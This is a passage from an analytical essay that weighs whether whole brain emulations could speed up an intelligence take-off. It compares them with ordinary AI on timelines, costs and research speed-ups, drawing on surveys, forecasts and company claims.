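How much that boost is worth depends on how much of the work is thinking. Sotala discusses Amdahl's law, a rule for how much a program gains from extra processors, and the same arithmetic applies here:

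overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

f is the share of the time that researchers spend thinking and n is how much faster they think. With n at 5, a project that is 90 percent thinking would go 3.6 times faster. A project that is half thinking and half waiting for experiments would go 1.7 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinkers could only double its speed.

Yudkowsky gives mathematics as a field that depends almost entirely on thinking. At the other extreme, doubling the speed of astronomers might achieve little, because they would still have to wait for telescopes. He argues that most research is closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night, which suggests that progress is limited more by scientists than by instruments. This is a good argument about people, but a laboratory that is open eight hours a day can only triple the use of its instruments by staying open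 around the clock, so emulations working five times faster could soon be waiting for equipment. Yudkowsky expects that they would then invest heavily in faster equipment, and might get more out of existing data. He accepts that new equipment takes longer to build than new software.

Delays matter even when improvement feeds on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the strength of the feedback from the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. Yudkowsky's reactor example shows how much delays can slow growth. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, but a small share of them came late, so the reaction took two minutes to double. With the same multiplication and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. If every improvement to an emulation needed a ten-week test before the next could build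 on it, there could be only five rounds of improvement a year, however many copies were working.

### What evolution suggests about better brains

Yudkowsky expects large returns mainly because of human evolution. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees' and have much the same overall anatomy, yet people can do far more with them. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans also didn't take ten times as long as the earlier step from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement were much harder than the last.

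He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. If extra thinking had been of little use to our ancestors, more efficient brain design would have let them do the same thinking with smaller brains and use the energy elsewhere. Instead their brains grew, which suggests that better design made additional brain tissue more valuable.

The opposing case is that much of the human advantage came from language, which let people build on one another's discoveries. A species can gain language only once, and emulations would already have it. Yudkowsky agrees that such one-time gains exist but doubts that a species as young as ours has already had all of them. He also considers the objection that evolution may have put unusually strong pressure on human brains, which could hide the growing difficulty of improving them. He replies that a mutation with a very small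 benefit usually dies out. Even one that raises an animal's reproductive success by 3 percent has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population, and in a population of 500,000 the spread would take around 875 generations. So if the benefits of greater intelligence had become tiny, he argues, human intelligence would have stopped evolving.

This is reasonable evidence that better brains than ours are possible, and perhaps that they need not be very different. It is weaker evidence that anyone could turn an existing emulation into one. Evolution changed the genes that guide a brain's growth and then tested the result over a lifetime. An emulation starts as a finished adult brain, and a scan doesn't show how to grow a different one. Yudkowsky expects engineers to do better than evolution because they can plan ahead. A random search on emulations would lack that advantage,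 but it could still spread a useful change to every copy in a single round instead of 875 generations.

Yudkowsky also describes the pessimistic view, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, each equal step in performance takes several times as much work as the last. If research results grew with the logarithm of effort in this way, a million researchers would achieve only six times as much as ten. The gains from choosing the best of a fixed group of volunteers level off similarly. The evolutionary record is evidence against such steeply diminishing returns for brains in general, but it can't rule them out for changes to a single adult brain.

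For the first emulations, r is probably below 1, because the easy improvements are limited, most changes would do harm, and the most informative tests are slow. But r could rise as researchers learned more. They could compare each altered copy with an unaltered one given exactly the same experiences, which is impossible with living brains. Enough of these experiments might show which parts of the brain limit its intelligence, and engineers could then redesign those parts instead of searching at random. Progress might be slow for years after the first emulation and then speed up.

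## Would ordinary AI get there first?

Ordinary AI would probably reach human level before emulation does, although the latest dates forecast for human-level AI overlap with the earliest dates forecast for emulation. An emulation could start a take-off only if it arrived before ordinary AI of similar ability, or if it could do something that such AI couldn't. Most of the arguments for rapid growth among emulations were made between 2008 and 2014, when no AI could do much of a researcher's job.

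### What experts expected in 2025

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 people in February and March 2025 which kind of digital mind would come first. They defined a digital mind as a computer system that has subjective experiences and can be helped or harmed at least about as much as a typical person. The respondents included 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 people working on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The table gives their median answers.

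| Kind of system | Chance that it could be conscious in principle | Chance that it will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, such as a language model | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | – | 20% |

Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely to be conscious, but that machine learning was more than three times as likely to come first, mainly because it gets more funding. One argument was that an emulation would come first only if progress towards conscious machine-learning systems stopped.

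A take-off depends on ability, though, and an AI might do excellent research without experiencing anything. Caviola and Saad also asked how likely the first digital mind was to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median answer was 27.5 percent. A human emulation would presumably be conscious, so this figure covers both emulations and other conscious AI that arrive before AGI. The chance of an emulation arriving before AGI should therefore be lower. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

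### Purpose-built AI in late 2026

By October 2026, AI was already doing part of the work of improving AI. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

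Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match or outperform people, even when they have similar training and look at the same data. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. They also describe a large survey of AI researchers, whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. The surveyed researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, and rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

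*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The table compares its median forecast with forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus and with two forecasts for emulation.

| Source | What would exist | Date |
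|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, on its demanding definition | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Schons, 2026 | First human emulation | Late 2040s, on optimistic assumptions |
| Sandberg, 2014 | First human emulation | 2064, if ever |

In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons says his date for a human emulation could be 20 to 50 years too early. The date also depends on researchers first emulating a brain of under a million neurons. He expects a convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion and the first human emulation to cost tens of billions.

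AI comes first in most pairings of these forecasts, but not all. The institute's experts gave AGI about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80 percent chance before 2100. If they are right, emulation has time to catch up. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

### How AI would speed up emulation

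Better AI would also make emulation arrive sooner. It would help most with tracing neurons, correcting the traces and fitting models to recordings, because these steps happen on computers. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, Google's tracing tool, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. For a human brain, that would cut proofreading from about 150 million person-years to about 1.9 million, and further progress in AI might remove nearly all the rest.

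AI might also replace some laboratory experiments with simulations of the molecules inside neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 forum post that estimated the cost of running an emulation, puts the price of a simulated measurement at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of a real one. It predicts that AI will find much cheaper ways to simulate molecules, whereas AI can't do much to make neurons grow faster.

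Other steps depend on chemistry and living animals. Preparing a human brain chemically takes at least several weeks, however good the AI is. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the team later finds that it failed to label an important molecule, it can't label and rescan that brain. The only safe way to find such mistakes is to emulate animals first and compare the emulations with the original animals.

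Schons doubts that AI's gains would multiply across dozens of steps that must happen in order, because the steps AI couldn't speed up would soon take most of the time. He adds that much of the necessary skill comes from years of practice in the laboratory.

### How long after AGI?

The forum post estimates how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow:

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
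|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons and synapses change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Each mistake costs weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation, then the number of microscopes |

The steps mostly have to happen in this order. The writer concludes that the work would take about six months at best and could easily take more than twelve. The shortest times in the table add up to seven months, so finishing in six would require some steps to overlap. The longest times add up to twenty months.

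Several assumptions make the estimate look too short. It starts from the arrival of AGI but relies on a superintelligent AI to remove every delay that isn't physical. If take-off is slow, an AI that capable might come years after the first AGI. The writer also calculates that scanning a human brain in one year would take 16,000 microscopes of a kind that doesn't exist yet, so finishing in four months would take at least 48,000. Somebody would have to build them, at a cost of perhaps $10 billion, before knowing whether the mouse emulation worked.

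The time allowed for testing is also short. A ten-week test of whether the emulation still learns normally would take most of the time allowed for the mouse. The writer suggests that a careful team might also want to emulate a monkey before risking a human brain.

The estimate could instead be too long if AI found a much better way to scan brains. X-ray methods can already image fixed tissue at a resolution finer than 40 nanometres without slicing it, but only in samples tens of micrometres across. At today's speed, scanning a human brain this way would take millions of years. The writer doubts that even a superintelligence could avoid having to extract petabytes of detail from a brain, but admits to not having looked into it very hard. Six to twelve months is therefore best read as a rough minimum for a well-funded project with extremely capable AI and good luck.

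### What an hour of work would cost

An emulation that arrived soon after AGI would still be at a disadvantage on price. The table compares the earlier figures for people and emulations with the cost of running a leading AI model, also at $2 per chip per hour.

| Worker | Cost of one hour's work |
|---|---|
| Experienced professional | $200 |
| Detailed emulation, in real time | $40,000 |
| Detailed emulation, at five times human speed | $8,000 |
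| One copy of a leading AI model, on 8 to 16 chips | $16 to $32 |

The gap is wider for some individual tasks. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and a 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, an AI would write the memo for 3 to 9 cents. If the work took four hours, a person would cost $800 in wages and an emulation would cost $32,000 to $160,000.

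The memo comparison understates the cost of using AI, because many models produce far more text while reasoning than they show in the answer, and someone may need to check the result. If the AI used 100 times as many tokens and a professional spent an hour checking its work, the memo would cost a little over $200. The emulation would still cost more than 150 times as much.

Most of the gap comes from the biological detail. An emulation that ran on 15 chips would cost $30 an hour, about the same as the AI model. The forum writer expects AI to stay ahead even then, because evolution had to build brains from slow chemistry and much of what brains do is unrelated to abstract thought. This is plausible but unproven, since brains learn from far less data than language models do.

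### Why a late emulation would add little

The argument from hardware overhang depends on plenty of computers being available when the first emulation works. If AGI came first, those computers would already be running AI. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, switching the chips to it would slow research down unless each hour of emulated work was worth more than 250 to 500 hours of the AI's work. If future models needed 100 chips per copy, that figure would fall to 40 hours.

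The forum writer estimates that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One percent of them could run either 20 emulations, which would together do the work of at most 100 people, or 25,000 to 50,000 copies of an AI model. A few extra researchers would barely affect a take-off that already had so many AI workers.

AI could also multiply the way Hanson and Shulman expected emulations to. Caviola and Saad asked how quickly digital minds would grow in number if the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median respondent expected their combined capacity for welfare to match that of 1,000 people after one year and a billion people after five. One comment was that brain simulations might spread more slowly.

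Whether an emulation could arrive during take-off also depends on how long take-off lasts. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in three months, an emulation that took another year to build would arrive too late. If the same change took twenty years, the emulation could arrive near the beginning. Even then, it would make little difference unless it became much cheaper or could do something that AI couldn't.

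### If AI stalls or governments pause it

Emulation has its best chance of coming first if AI stops short of human level for decades. Today's AI could still keep reducing the cost of tracing and proofreading while neuroscientists did the laboratory work. But the stall would probably have to last into the late 2040s, even on Schons's optimistic schedule. AI would also have to remain too weak to do most research, because an AI that missed the strictest definitions of AGI could still be cheaper and more useful than an emulation.

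A deliberate pause could have the same effect, but its timing matters. If governments stopped AI development before AGI, emulation researchers would not have the AI help that was supposed to shorten their work to a year, so they would need a pause lasting decades. If governments paused only once AI could do advanced research, and still allowed its use for emulation, a year or two might be enough.

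The forum writer models a pause that is equally likely to collapse in any month:

chance that the pause lasts T months = e^(−T/L)

L is the pause's average length in months. If an emulation takes 12 months to build, a pause with an average length of six months has a 14 percent chance of lasting long enough. The chance rises to 37 percent with an average of 12 months and 72 percent with an average of 36 months.

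Work done before the pause would help only a little. The writer guesses that spending $100 million now would make emulation arrive about 0.3 months sooner after AGI, which would add at most 0.9 percentage points to the chance of finishing before the pause collapsed. The writer also gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all and a 10 percent chance that countries could then agree on a pause, which together make a 1 percent chance that a pause would let emulations play an important part. Both 10 percent figures are guesses, and anyone who thinks a long pause is likely should put the combined chance much higher.

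### If far more money arrives

Emulation research is so small that a few large funders could change its prospects. Its greatest need is data, which more money can buy. The Chinese edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists what each level of funding might achieve. About $100 million could pay for a serious attempt to emulate an insect, or for a first map of a mouse's wiring. About $1 billion could pay for an attempt at a mouse emulation or part of a human wiring map. Human emulation would need an international consortium with at least $10 billion, about a decade from now or later.

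AI already attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the forum writer accepts that similar spending on emulation would bring it meaningfully sooner. A convincing emulation of a fly or a mouse might persuade investors to spend that much.

Money would take time to help, though, because the field has few specialists and new laboratories need years to hire and train staff. The writer expects almost no benefit from extra funding if AGI is less than five years away. Even if AGI is 20 years away, the writer guesses that all the field's work before then would shorten the work left afterwards by only about three months, because AI could quickly redo most of it. A large increase in funding would therefore help emulation come first mainly if AGI were several decades away.

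### Brain data as a help to ordinary AI

Training on brain recordings is a way to improve purpose-built AI, so brain-trained models don't have to beat it. If recordings ever gave a model an important new ability, the leading AI companies could add it to their systems, which would speed up a take-off that had already begun. The gains so far have been small, and in the one set of experiments that compared model sizes, larger models gained less. Brain data could therefore have less to contribute if AI progresses rapidly.

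Unfinished emulation research might also help ordinary AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would be dangerous, because AI developers can use partial knowledge of the brain long before anyone can emulate a whole one. A commenter replies that mapping whole brains is one of the parts of emulation research most likely to do good. Either way, the research would influence take-off through its effect on AI, and earlier estimates suggest this effect is small unless the research leads to a breakthrough.

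### Copies of a trusted person

An emulation of a particular person would have that person's knowledge, loyalties and values, which no general-purpose AI would have. A government that distrusted its AI systems might want a thousand copies of one respected scientist to check the systems' work, even if using AI to check it were cheaper.

The forum writer finds this unconvincing because scanning would kill the scientist, small errors in the chemistry could leave the copy "effectively drunk or insane", and even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. The writer also argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation. This point is weaker, because researchers could record every spike in an emulation, although they might not know how to interpret the recordings.

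Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would behave like a generic human brain without anyone's memories or personality. A copy of a chosen person would come later still, and by then AI might have taken over most of the work. A trusted copy who supervised AI would more likely slow a take-off than speed it up.

### What proponents say they expect

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, is much more optimistic about dates. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, with a human brain as its long-term goal. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), a summary of an interview with the company's co-founder, gives a timeline of 5 to 10 years for people to start moving their minds to computers.

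Eon's scanning figures make its date for emulating a mouse brain hard to believe. *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, an undated Eon Systems web page, gives the volume of mouse brain scanned as 1.81 cubic millimetres and the rate as one cubic millimetre a month, "and accelerating". If the rate stayed constant, scanning a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take about 37 years. To finish in two years, Eon would have to average nearly 19 cubic millimetres a month, and that would leave no time for tracing neurons or building the model. Researchers cited by the MIT McGovern Institute expect mapping a mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years.

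Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, which may be a draft, sets a price of $100,000 per upload in the sixth year of its plan. The forum writer estimates that scanning one human brain would cost about $1 billion to $4 billion even with much faster microscopes, or 10,000 to 40,000 times as much. The page also calls uploading "the only credible path to aligned superintelligence" (superintelligence whose goals fit human values), because a digital human is supposedly "aligned by definition". But people often harm one another, and making a copy more intelligent could change its values.

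In Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston doubts that a computer could ever fully simulate a human connectome, because experience is always reshaping the connections. This is a strong objection to running a scan with fixed connections, but a weaker one to an emulation with accurate rules for updating them.

Even Eon doesn't expect emulation to come before powerful AI. The company presents its work as a way for people to flourish once superintelligence exists. According to TBPN Digest, Wissner-Gross thinks AGI arrived in 2020 with GPT-3 and that AI companies' systems are already improving themselves, which would mean the take-off has begun without emulation.
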